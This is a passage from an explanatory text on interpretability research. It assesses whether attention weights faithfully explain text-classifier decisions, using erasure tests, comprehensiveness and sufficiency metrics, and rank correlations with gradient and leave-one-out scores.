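Real language models have items like this, called attention sinks. In many attention heads, the first token of the text receives a large weight while its value vector is close to zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that the head's output is then roughly the renormalised sum over the other tokens, multiplied by their share of the weight. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) mentions a case where the first token received 65% of the attention. If its value vector were zero, removing its weight without renormalising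 would not change the head's output, but renormalising would divide the remaining weights by 0.35 and make the output almost three times as long. Serrano and Smith renormalised to keep the sum at a familiar length, but at a sink, renormalising would give it an unfamiliar one.

Renormalising the remaining attention weights can change results a great deal. Mudarisov and colleagues kept only the highest-weighted tokens at every head and layer of several language models, and estimated how many tokens each model needed to keep its prediction loss within 5% of normal. Gemma-7B needed 226 tokens without renormalisation and 7 with it, while Mistral-7B needed 14 and 8. The two sets of estimates may not come from the same text, but that could hardly explain a drop from 226 to 7.

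Renormalising the attention weights affects decision flips less than it affects divergences. In the example, renormalising multiplies the log-odds by a positive number, which cannot change their sign, so erasing item 2 flips the decision with or without it. Renormalising could change whether the decision flips only if the last layer had a constant term, which the attention weights don't scale.

Erasing a single item flips a decision between two classes when the remaining items favour the other class on balance. In the example, item 2 contributes 0.6 to a total of 0.4, so the remaining items favour B. If every item favoured A by itself, no single erasure could change the decision, however important some items were. The same holds with more classes, because an average of representations that all favour A also favours A.

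### Four datasets and 24 classifiers

Serrano and Smith ran these tests in 2019 on one topic dataset, Yahoo Answers, and three datasets of rated reviews, from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Yahoo and IMDB have ten classes, while Amazon and Yelp have five. The test sets range from 13,548 texts for IMDB to 650,000 for Amazon.

Half of their classifiers are hierarchical attention networks, which attend first to words and then to sentences. For these networks, the tests erase at the sentence level, so an "item" is a whole sentence. The other half are flat networks, which attend once to all the words. Each kind uses a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder or no encoder, which makes six designs. Training each design on four datasets gives 24 models.

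The models' accuracy was modest, ranging from 45.4% to 75.5%. But the tests compare each model with itself, so wrong outputs count as much as right ones.

### Results for the top-weighted item

For the vast majority of texts, erasing the top-weighted item changed the output distribution more than erasing the random one. Nearly all the exceptions had a $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$ close to zero, and most occurred where the two items had similar attention weights. The hierarchical Yahoo models, however, had a fair number of exceptions at larger differences in weight.

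This result favors attention, but comparison with a random item is a weak test because the result follows partly from arithmetic. The effect of erasing an item is its weight times a difference between representations. Even if a model assigned weights without regard to content, erasing an item with a weight of 0.5 would usually have a larger effect than erasing one with a weight of 0.05.

The sizes of the effects are harder to reconcile with the usual reading of a heat-map. Even when the top item's weight exceeded the random item's by 0.4, many $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$ values were close to zero. They rose clearly only at larger differences, where one item held most of the weight. The rise began at slightly smaller differences in models whose encoders mixed less context into each representation.

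A large difference in weight can come with almost no difference in effect for at least two reasons. The top item may resemble the average of the others, as when several sentences make the same complaint. Or the model may be so confident that even a large change in log-odds produces little divergence. A fall in log-odds from 8 to 6 gives a divergence of about 0.0005 nats. Erasing item 1 in the example gave ten times that, although the log-odds moved by only 0.4. Plotting $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$ against $\Delta\alpha$ cannot show which explanation applies.

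For decision flips, Serrano and Smith sorted the texts by which of the two erasures changed the model's decision. These are the percentages for the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders:

| Dataset | Average sentences per text | Both erasures flip | Only the top item flips | Only the random item flips | Neither flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 6.2 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 2.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 84.2 |
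| Amazon | 4.3 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 1.5 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 87.7 |

The two columns to compare are those where exactly one erasure flips the decision. If the top item were no more important than any other, they would be about equal. The top item alone flipped the decision between 2.8 times (Amazon) and 8.7 times (IMDB) as often as the random item alone. Serrano and Smith set a stricter standard, that the random item alone should almost never flip the decision if attention is interpretable. On Amazon, it did so in 26% of the cases where exactly one erasure flipped the decision. Amazon reviews average only 4.3 sentences, so the random item is often the one with the second-highest weight, which may partly explain this figure.

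Serrano and Smith found the last column most surprising, because erasing the top-weighted sentence left the decision unchanged in 86% to 91% of texts, even though many of the texts have only a few sentences. They suggest that the evidence is often spread over the text. For instance, a question about sport may mention the sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to classify the question.

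The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) summarises the evidence against attention more starkly, as showing that removing high-attention tokens often had little impact, while removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused catastrophic failures. The 2019 single-erasure experiments support the first claim much better than the second, because erasing a random item only rarely flipped a decision that erasing the highest-attention item did not.

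### Reading a low flip rate

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, lists the percentage of decisions that flip when the token ranked most important is removed as a measure of faithfulness. It takes a low score as a sign that the token was not decisive. But a score can also be low because no single item can flip the decision, in which case even a perfect ranking will score low. On this measure alone, attention would look poor on Yahoo, where removing the top item flipped about 9% of decisions.

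To judge the attention ranking, we need to know whether another item would have done better. Serrano and Smith reran the test with two other choices of top item. The first was the item with the largest gradient, where a slight increase in attention weight would most raise the probability of the chosen class. The second was the item with the largest product of gradient and attention weight. In all 24 models, the top item by the product flipped more decisions than the top item by attention. The top item by gradient alone flipped fewer decisions than the top item by attention in 14 of the 24 models.

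So the attention weight carries information that the gradient lacks, but the item with the highest weight was often not the best single item to erase. The three-item example shows why the product of weight and gradient does so well. With two classes and a linear last layer, the gradient is proportional to an item's push, and the product is proportional to its contribution to the total. The contributions are 0, 0.6 and -0.2, so the product ranks item 2 first, and item 2 is the only one whose erasure can flip the decision. Attention ranks item 1 first, although it contributes nothing to the total.

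### What single erasures leave open

These tests bear only on the weaker claim about attention, except in models that keep each input separate until the attention layer.

A forecasting model for medical time series comes close to that exception. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) apply attention weights to vectors that each come from one measured variable, such as heart rate, so an erasure concerns a named input. They followed Serrano and Smith's procedure but masked three variables at a time. Masking the three with the highest attention weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, while masking the three with the lowest changed it by about -0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful.

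The comparison is easier to pass than it looks, because an erasure's effect is proportional to the weight it removes. Variables with almost no weight will have almost no effect unless their vectors are very large, so a model could rank its top ten variables in the wrong order and still pass. Joshi and Hauskrecht also measured error against the true values, as Li and colleagues did with correct labels, so the test shows which variables help the model to be accurate.

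Applying the procedure to language models raises further problems, some of which Serrano and Smith point out. With tens of thousands of possible next words, almost any erasure might change the top one, so a decision flip no longer separates important items from unimportant ones. Serrano and Smith tested only final attention layers. An erasure in an earlier layer changes the input to every later layer, so the experimenter has to rerun those too and loses the isolation that made the design attractive.

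Even in a classifier with one attention layer, erasing items one at a time can give the wrong order when the evidence is spread out. Suppose three items have attention weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and pushes towards A of 2, 2 and -1. The log-odds of A are 1.7, with items 1 and 2 contributing 0.9 each. Erasing either of them lowers the log-odds only to 1.45, because the other remains. Erasing item 3, which weakly opposed the decision, raises them to 2.0. Item 3 therefore has the largest effect, whether measured by log-odds or divergence, and a one-item test would rank it above the two items that the decision rests on. The attention weights give a better order here, but showing this requires erasing items 1 and 2 together, which flips the decision to B.

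## Comparing importance rankings when none is known to be right

Erasing several items together can reveal evidence that single erasures miss, but someone has to choose which items to erase. In Serrano and Smith's ideal importance ranking, the top items form the smallest set whose removal changes the model's decision. For example, if no single erasure changes the decision but erasing items 1 and 2 together does, those two items belong at the top.

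To test a ranking against this ideal, we would erase every possible set of items from a text, note which erasures flip the decision, and find the smallest set that does. We would then erase items from the top of the ranking down and check whether flipping the decision takes more removals than that minimum. But a text with $n$ items has $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets, which is 127 for seven sentences and about $2 \times 10^{31}$ for the 104 words of an average Yahoo question. Serrano and Smith call the search computationally prohibitive. This is clearly true when the items are words, but much less so for their hierarchical models, which typically attend to ten or fewer sentences.

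### Erasing down four rankings

Their substitute is to compare attention with other rankings of the same items. For each ranking, they erase the first item, then the first two, and so on, renormalising the remaining weights each time, until the decision changes. The result is the fraction of items they had to remove:

$$F = \frac{\text{number of items removed when the decision first flips}}{n}$$

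A lower fraction is better. In 2019 they ran the test on their 24 classifiers with four rankings:

- attention weight, from highest to lowest;
- the gradient of the chosen class's probability with respect to each attention weight, from highest to lowest;
- the product of the gradient and the attention weight;
- a random order, as a baseline.

Because the last layer is linear before its softmax, we can write out the gradient for a chosen class $A$:

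$$\frac{\partial p_A}{\partial \alpha_i} = p_A \sum_k p_k\,(w_A - w_k)^\top h_i$$

The factor $p_A$ is the same for every item, so the gradient orders items by how strongly each representation favours $A$ over the other classes, with each of those classes weighted by its predicted probability. The item's own attention weight doesn't directly affect the order.

In the earlier three-item example, the attention weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the pushes towards class A were 0, 2 and -1. Item 2 ranks first by both the gradient and the product.

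| Ranking | Order | Probability of A after one removal | After two removals | Removals before the flip | Attention weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1, 2, 3 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Gradient | 2, 1, 3 | 0.43 | – | 1 | 0.30 |
| Product | 2, 1, 3 | 0.43 | – | 1 | 0.30 |

Of the six possible random orders, two flip the decision at the first removal and one at the second. In the other three, the decision never switches to B.

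### What a quicker flip proves

The gradient's result in the example proves that attention did not put a smallest set at the top, because erasing one item was enough to change the decision and following the attention ranking took two. This doesn't depend on whether gradients measure importance, since a random ranking that started with item 2 would prove the same. Erasing item 1 was unnecessary, because the decision stays at B if we put item 1 back after erasing items 1 and 2.

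Even if attention flips a decision as quickly as all three rival rankings, a smaller set that none of the four identified might also flip it. The test can therefore count against attention, but a good result shows only that attention did as well as these three rivals. A rival ranking that beats attention isn't necessarily correct either. Serrano and Smith reserve the term "gold standard" for the smallest set that flips the decision, whereas some earlier work had applied it to the gradient.

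For classifiers like theirs, there is in fact a way to find that set without trying every combination. Take one competing class $k$, and let $d_i = (w_A - w_k)^\top h_i + b_A - b_k$ be item $i$'s push towards $A$ over $k$, including the constant terms. If we erase a set $R$ and renormalise, $A$'s lead over $k$ is

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_{i \in R}\alpha_i}\;\sum_{i \notin R}\alpha_i d_i$$

The fraction in front is positive, so $k$ overtakes $A$ exactly when the remaining terms $\alpha_i d_i$ add up to less than zero. Erasing the items with the largest terms first brings the sum below zero in the fewest erasures. Doing this for each competing class and keeping the smallest count gives the exact minimum, provided that at least one item remains. A model with ten classes needs nine sorted lists per text. The shortcut depends on the linear last layer and on erasing at the final attention layer, so it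 would not work for most language models.

The same algebra shows that the product ranking has a built-in advantage. With two classes and equal constant terms, it sorts items by exactly these terms and always finds a smallest set. With more classes, it averages over the competing classes, so it may not find a smallest set, but we should expect it to do well. The plain gradient is the more interesting comparison because it ignores the attention weights.

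### Attention against the gradient

Sixteen of the 24 models have an encoder. In ten of those, the gradient ranking flipped the decision with fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all sixteen, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. The attention ranking often flipped decisions sooner than a random order, so the weights carry some information about importance. The product ranking often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient ranking.

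In the models where the ratio was as low as 1.6 to 1, the gradient ranking was faster in about 62% of the texts where the two rankings differed in speed, and attention was faster in the rest. These results are good evidence that attention often fails to find a smallest set, but much weaker evidence that we should replace attention heat-maps with gradient ones.

The gradient's advantage also depends on erasing several items, since in single erasures it often did worse than attention. Serrano and Smith infer that the advantage must come from texts where both rankings need more than one removal. The arithmetic suggests that this is because an item can push strongly towards the chosen class but have almost no attention weight, so erasing it alone achieves little. Over a long series of removals, however, the gradient ranking leaves the items that oppose the decision until last, while an attention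 ranking mixes them with items that support it. Erasing an opposing item makes the chosen class's lead larger or at least harder to overturn.

A defender of attention could fairly object that the test marks it down for not showing a direction, which it was never meant to show. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their definition of importance is strict, and that high weights might instead mark the items that push hardest towards any class. They did not include a ranking by the absolute size of the gradient, which would have shown how much of attention's deficit comes from the missing sign. The test is still fair when people read a heat-map as the reason for the chosen class, because that reading assumes a direction.

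### Could the differences lie in the tiny weights?

Most attention weights over a long text are very small. Suppose the attention and gradient rankings agree on every large weight and differ only among weights such as 0.0011 and 0.0010. The attention ranking might then require many more removals, even though no one reading the heat-map would have thought such small differences meant anything. Counting the items removed would make attention look far worse than it is.

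To check whether the rankings differ only among tiny weights, Serrano compares how much of the original attention weight each ranking had removed when the decision flipped. If they did, these totals would be almost equal. But for most models, the distribution of totals was lower by about 0.25 or more for the gradient and the product than for attention. Erasing items in the gradient or product order skipped some with substantial weight, removed others that attention ranked lower, and often flipped the decision sooner. In the three-item example, the total is 0.30 for the gradient and 0.80 for attention, because the gradient order skips the item with half of the attention.

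For any given number of removals, an attention ranking removes as much attention weight as possible, so another ranking that flips the decision with no more removals can never have a higher total. The totals are therefore not independent evidence for the gradient ranking. The check does show that the rankings disagree even in the part that people look at.

Serrano and Smith excluded texts with only one item from these comparisons, because such texts have only one possible order. If the decision on a longer text had not changed by the time one representation was left, they removed that one too and gave the last layer a vector of zeros. The output then depends only on the layer's constant terms, so the model predicts the same class for every text. The decision on a text already in that class might never change, and they also excluded texts where it never did. These texts all come from one class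 per model and include some of its most stable decisions, so the published fractions probably understate how long decisions last.

### Decisions that outlast most of the text

Serrano and Smith were surprised by how many removals were needed under every ranking. For some combinations of model and dataset, the median or even the lower quartile of the fraction removed was 1 or very close to it. A lower quartile near 1 means that nearly everything had to be removed in three quarters of the texts. This was especially striking in flat networks with recurrent encoders, which attend to every word of texts that average between 73 and 395 words. With five or ten classes available, one might have expected the prediction to switch to another class much earlier.

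When the fraction is exactly 1, the decision flipped only after every representation had been removed, leaving a vector of zeros. The last remaining representation still favoured the original class by itself. If every representation in the text does so, no ranking can flip the decision earlier, and attention ties with the other rankings.

Serrano and Smith conclude that in many cases the highly weighted items are not the reason for the decision. Their counts of how many items must be erased before the decision flips don't establish this. Suppose that a text has 200 representations, all favouring "Sports" equally, and ten of them hold 0.9 of the attention. Erasing those ten and renormalising makes the other weights ten times as large, so the decision stays at "Sports", even though the ten supplied most of the original weighted sum. A late flip therefore shows that the model could reach the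 same decision without the highly weighted items, but not that it didn't use them.

Their worry about explanations still holds despite this objection. A heat-map is useful because a reader can look at a few dark words and learn why the model decided as it did. If a decision changes only after hundreds of words are removed, even a perfect ranking gives the reader a list too long to take in.

### Recurrent encoders, convolutions and no encoder

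With six designs, Serrano and Smith could test their suspicion that recurrent encoders delay the flips by spreading the evidence. If they are right, flips should come sooner when the encoder can carry information only a short distance, and soonest when there is no encoder.

The results follow that order. In flat networks, decisions flipped much sooner with convolutional encoders than with recurrent ones. The fraction of items removed fell sharply again when there was no encoder. Even in the Amazon model, where the fractions had a very long tail, only 0.5% to 12.4% of texts, depending on the ranking, needed more than half their words removed to flip the decision. The difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was much weaker in hierarchical networks. This is also expected, because their final attention layer weights sentences, and a window of five sentences covers most of a text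 that has only six or seven.

Attention also did better relative to the other rankings as encoders were removed. Without them, it was generally at least as good as the gradient, although the product was often still more efficient. The case for a heat-map over words is strongest in these models.

Decisions may also flip sooner in models without encoders because those decisions are more fragile and change when almost anything is missing. Random orders mostly flipped decisions sooner in these models too, even though a random order isn't based on where the evidence is. Serrano and Smith saw this most clearly on Amazon and offer a plausible cause. Without an encoder, a word has the same vector in every review, so the same vector for "love" is used in reviews with different ratings. The Amazon dataset has more than twice as many documents per distinct word vector as any of the other datasets. Accuracy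 on Amazon also fell, from 56.6% in the flat recurrent model to 50.2% in the flat model without an encoder.

In topic classification, "basketball" is a clear sign of a question about sport, whereas in review rating, "like" hardly separates an 8 from a 9. In the single-erasure tests, models without encoders generally had more texts where at least one of the two erasures flipped the decision, but the flat Yahoo model, a topic classifier, was an exception. We would expect this pattern if uncertain word vectors were making the decisions on reviews fragile.

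Fragility can also make attention look better relative to its rivals, because the rankings can't differ much when one or two removals are enough to change the decision under any sensible ranking. Comparing texts on which the models had equally large leads over the second class would help to separate the two explanations. For now, the difference between recurrent and convolutional models is the better evidence that encoders spread information, because their accuracies are closer and the reported improvement of random orders was for models without encoders.

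### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

All these tests need decisions that are hard to flip, but a language model's choice of next word is easy to flip. If "glad" has a probability of 0.21 and "happy" 0.20, every ranking could succeed in changing the choice at the first removal. Serrano and Smith say that extending their approach to text generation would require a different threshold for a meaningful change in the output.

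One alternative is to drop the threshold and measure the change in probability. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, define two such measures. Let $x$ be the text, $\hat{y}$ the class that the model chose, $r$ the top-ranked words, and $x \setminus r$ the text without them:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r)$$

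$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the top-ranked words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, so a low value is good. Either can be negative. To avoid depending on one choice of how many words to take, DeYoung and colleagues also average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

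The measures delete words from the input, so they test the stronger claim that attention ranks words. We can adapt them to the weaker claim by erasing at the attention layer instead. In the three-item example, attention's top item has a comprehensiveness of -0.09, because the model becomes more confident without it, and a sufficiency of 0.10. The gradient's top item has a comprehensiveness of 0.17 and a sufficiency of -0.28. Both measures favour the gradient, and they would show a difference even if no decision had flipped.

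DeYoung and colleagues tested four rankings, including LIME, which scores words by fitting a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the text. These are the averaged scores from 2019 on film reviews (Movies), fact-checking (FEVER) and judgments about whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI):

| Ranking | Movies, compr. | Movies, suff. | FEVER, compr. | FEVER, suff. | e-SNLI, compr. | e-SNLI, suff. |
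|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On comprehensiveness, the gradient and LIME beat attention on all seven datasets. The sufficiency results are less consistent. Attention beat the gradient on Movies and FEVER, but it only matched a random ranking on FEVER and did worse than random on e-SNLI. LIME's success is partly expected, since it learns its scores by altering the input and measuring how the output changes, which is very close to what the measures do.

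### Problems with the graded measures

Both measures treat all the words in $r$ alike. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) point out that two methods can select "like" and "movie" as the top two words, rank them in opposite order, and get the same score. They also object that texts with whole words missing may be off-distribution. They instead remove part of every word's vector, by an amount that depends on the word's importance score $a_i$. For soft sufficiency, they keep each number in the vector with probability $a_i$, and for soft comprehensiveness, with probability $1 - a_i$.

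To compare the old and new measures, they counted how often each one scored a real method's explanation above a random one. The rate rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency, but choosing at random would give 0.5. Ties may account for some of the low values, because the measures turn negative changes into zeros and a tie does not count as a higher score. The comparison assumes that a real method is more faithful than a random ranking. That is probably true on average, but nobody can check it for a given text without ground truth. The choice of measure also affects which method looks best. DeepLift, one of the five methods tested, ranked first by soft comprehensiveness and fourth by the original version.

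Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) make a more damaging criticism in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They raised the scores without improving any explanation. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the top-ranked words, or had lost them. Complete texts went to the original model. For a text that had lost its top-ranked words, their program reported zero confidence in the original class, and for a text with only those words, it reported full confidence.

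On film reviews, this raised attention's comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89, while the model's accuracy on complete texts stayed the same. A random ranking's score rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME had scored without this change. The experiment shows that a high score can come entirely from how a model treats texts with words removed, which it would never receive in use. It doesn't show that ordinary scores are wrong by these amounts, because no one would build such a system by accident.

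Hsia and colleagues also found that a model's confidence can stay high after the top-ranked words are removed, just as its decision can flip late. When they removed the top 10% of words from each film review, the original model's confidence in its decision averaged 77.7%. When they kept only those words, it averaged 85.8%. Much of the evidence was evidently present both in those words and in the rest of the review.

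The measures are still in use. *CID* (2025) relies on them to show that a new explanation method beats its competitors, and *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) says they are widely recognised as reliable and effective.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why people who trust these measures don't search directly for the ranking with the best score. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already used both measures as search targets. Zhou and Shah build a ranking word by word, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On short film reviews, their search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020. LIME, the best of the five established methods they tried, reached 0.682 and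 0.033. LIME's rankings beat those of the other four methods but were not the best available by these measures. The same could be true of any attention ranking that wins a comparison with a few competitors.

Zhou and Shah worried that a ranking found this way might merely exploit the measure. They found no strong evidence of that, since the ranking also did well on average on several other measures and was competitive in tests with known answers. But their search is a way to look for the right ranking only if the measure defines importance, so anyone who doubts the measure has no reason to accept the result.

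Comparing scores between models is riskier than comparing rankings within one. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two models that each take a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second, so the correct ranking is obvious in both. If we remove the inputs in that order and average the total drop in output after each step, the first model's comprehensiveness is (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0)/4 = 0.75, and the second's is (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0)/4 = 0.90. The first score is lower only because that model spreads its weight more evenly across the inputs.

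In trained language models the gap can be much larger. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest attainable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect or rather poor. They propose to rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any ranking could reach on the same model and text:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

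This changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. The same caution applies to comparing encoders. If a recurrent model spreads its evidence widely, even the best possible ranking will require many removals, so a high count for attention does not by itself mean that attention ranks the representations worse in that model. Since Serrano and Smith's last layers are linear, one could compute the smallest set of removals that flips the decision for each text, then report how many more attention's ranking required in each model.

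## Comparing attention with other scores, and replacing the weights

Erasure tests evaluate an importance ranking by removing its top items and measuring how the output changes. In 2019, Jain and Wallace ran two other experiments that also don't require knowing which items are important. They checked whether attention weights agree with other importance scores, and searched for different weights that would have given nearly the same output. Both results seem to count against attention as an explanation, but it is less clear what they prove.

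### Attention against gradients and leave-one-out scores

Jain and Wallace tested models with a single attention layer on three kinds of task. In seven datasets, the model chose between two classes, such as positive or negative film reviews, posts about hockey or baseball, and hospital notes with or without a diagnosis of diabetes. Four datasets tested question answering, one with CNN news articles and three with artificial stories from bAbI. In the last dataset, SNLI, the model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They mostly used a recurrent encoder. For contrast, they also trained an "averaging" model, whose encoder transforms each word vector separately, without context from the other words.

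They compared the attention weights with two scores for the input words. For the leave-one-out score, they deleted one word, ran the whole model again, and measured the total variation distance between the old output $p$ and the new output $q$:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

With two classes, this is the change in probability, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 gives 0.20. The gradient score measures how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly and the attention weights stay fixed. Neither score has a sign, so the comparison doesn't penalize attention for lacking one.

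To compare two rankings they used Kendall's $\tau$, which counts pairs of words. If $C$ pairs come in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs come in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give -1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. These are some of the averages, with a range where the two or three classes differed:

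| Dataset | Attention and gradient, recurrent | Attention and gradient, averaging | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

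A value of 0.37 means the two rankings put about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On the hockey and baseball posts, the figure was only 54% to 57%. Agreement with the gradient was higher in the averaging model on every dataset. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder lowers agreement because it mixes information from different words.

### The attention weight inside the gradient

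Some algebra supports their suspicion, but it also makes the averaging model's high scores less impressive. In a model with two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the positive class and $\theta^\top h_i$ the push of representation $i$ towards it. If we leave out constant terms in the averaging encoder, the gradient score of word $i$ is

$$g_i = p(1-p)\,\alpha_i\,|\theta^\top h_i|$$

The attention weight $\alpha_i$ is a factor in the score, so the two rankings will tend to agree unless the pushes are largest where the weights are smallest. A $\tau$ of 0.65 is therefore partly a result of how the score is calculated.

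In the recurrent model, word $i$ can affect every representation. Writing $h_j^{(i)}$ for the rate at which representation $j$ changes as we scale up word $i$'s input, we get

$$g_i = p(1-p)\,\Big|\sum_j \alpha_j\,\theta^\top h_j^{(i)}\Big|$$

Word $i$'s own attention weight is now only one of many that affect its gradient score. In the earlier example, Model A attends to the comma, whose representation holds the verdict. "Terrible" would get a high gradient score and a low attention weight, so the two rankings would disagree even though the attention weights rank the representations correctly. The low correlations in recurrent models are therefore evidence that attention ranks words poorly, but they are weak evidence about how well it ranks representations.

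### Agreement when no method is known to be right

If there is a single right ranking, low agreement between two rankings means that at least one is wrong, but we can't tell which from the agreement alone. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this and say that they don't regard gradients as ground truth. They argue that attention disagreed with two reasonable measures, gradients and leave-one-out scores, which agreed much better with each other. On average, the correlation with leave-one-out scores was more than 0.2 higher for gradients than for attention, except on SNLI.

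Two measures can also agree because they have the same flaw. Suppose a model's output is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.1\,x_3$, where each $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three words present, the output is 1.1. Deleting only word 1 or only word 2 changes nothing, because the other word is enough to reach the cap. Deleting word 3 lowers the output by 0.1. The gradients are also 0, 0 and 0.1, because the sum $x_1 + x_2$ is well above the cap. Deletion and gradients therefore both rank word 3 first, yet deleting words 1 and 2 together lowers the output from 1.1 to 0.1. An attention ranking that put words 1 and 2 first would look wrong because it would disagree with both measures.

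Kendall's $\tau$ adds another difficulty because it counts every pair of words equally, including pairs that nobody looks at. Suppose two methods agree exactly on the top three words of a text and put the rest in unrelated orders. On average, $\tau$ would be 0.28 in a text of 20 words and 0.03 in a text of 179 words, the average length of the IMDB reviews. Jain and Wallace accept that irrelevant words may add noise, but reply that noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores as well. That is a fair reply to the claim that noise explains everything, but it doesn't show whether attention and gradients agree on the few words that a reader of a heat-map would notice.

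### Five rivals that disagree with each other

In 2022, Neely and colleagues tested whether newer methods agree well enough to serve as a standard. They compared attention with five of these methods on five datasets, using DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and a recurrent model like Jain and Wallace's. The methods included LIME, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients on a path from a blank input to the real one) and DeepLIFT (which compares the model's activations with those for a reference input). Because DistilBERT has several attention layers, they used attention rollout to combine the weights of all layers into one score per word.

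| Methods compared (average $\tau$) | Recurrent, IMDb | Recurrent, SNLI | DistilBERT, IMDb | DistilBERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

For the recurrent model on film reviews, attention is the outlier. LIME only alters inputs and observes outputs, while Integrated Gradients uses derivatives from inside the model, so their agreement of 0.65 is harder to attribute to a shared technique. In the other three columns, attention agrees with DeepLIFT better than Integrated Gradients does. Rejecting attention there for its low correlations would mean rejecting the established methods too.

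The remaining two methods both approximate the same quantity, called SHAP. On DistilBERT, the correlation between them was only 0.11 for IMDb and 0.04 for another set of film reviews. Each correlated much more strongly with the method it was built on, which suggests that high correlations partly reflect similarities in how the methods calculate their scores.

Neely and colleagues show heat-maps in which most methods highlight roughly the same words, although the average $\tau$ is 0.01. They conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. Their case against the correlations is convincing, but they propose instead to try several methods and have people judge which explanations match intuition, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

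### Comparing representations with representations

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) avoid the mismatch between words and representations by asking whether attention gives high weights to the representations that contain the most information about the model's output. For each dataset, they collected the representation with the highest weight in every text, then the one with the second-highest weight, and so on. For each rank, they estimated the mutual information between the representations and the outputs, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

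In a recurrent encoder with additive attention, attention weights consistently correlated positively with mutual information. This is essentially the design whose weights Jain and Wallace found to be poorly correlated with gradients. The two results are compatible if attention ranks representations fairly well but words badly. When several weights were nearly equal, their order did not match the order of information, which is another reason not to read much into small differences between weights.

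Like a probe, mutual information can detect information the model doesn't use. Wen and colleagues also pool the representations across a whole dataset, so the top-weighted ones could be the most informative on average even if attention ranked representations badly in many individual texts.

### Maps that teach a student

If no score can be the standard, perhaps explanations can be compared by how useful they are. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) do this for translation from German, French and Arabic into English in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation via Attention-Guided Knowledge Distillation*. They extract importance maps from a trained "teacher" model, with a score for each pair of source and target tokens. They then inject the maps into the attention mechanism of a smaller, untrained "student" by adding them to the student's attention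 scores, multiplying or averaging the two, or replacing the student's scores with the maps. They treat better translation by the student as evidence of a better explanation method.

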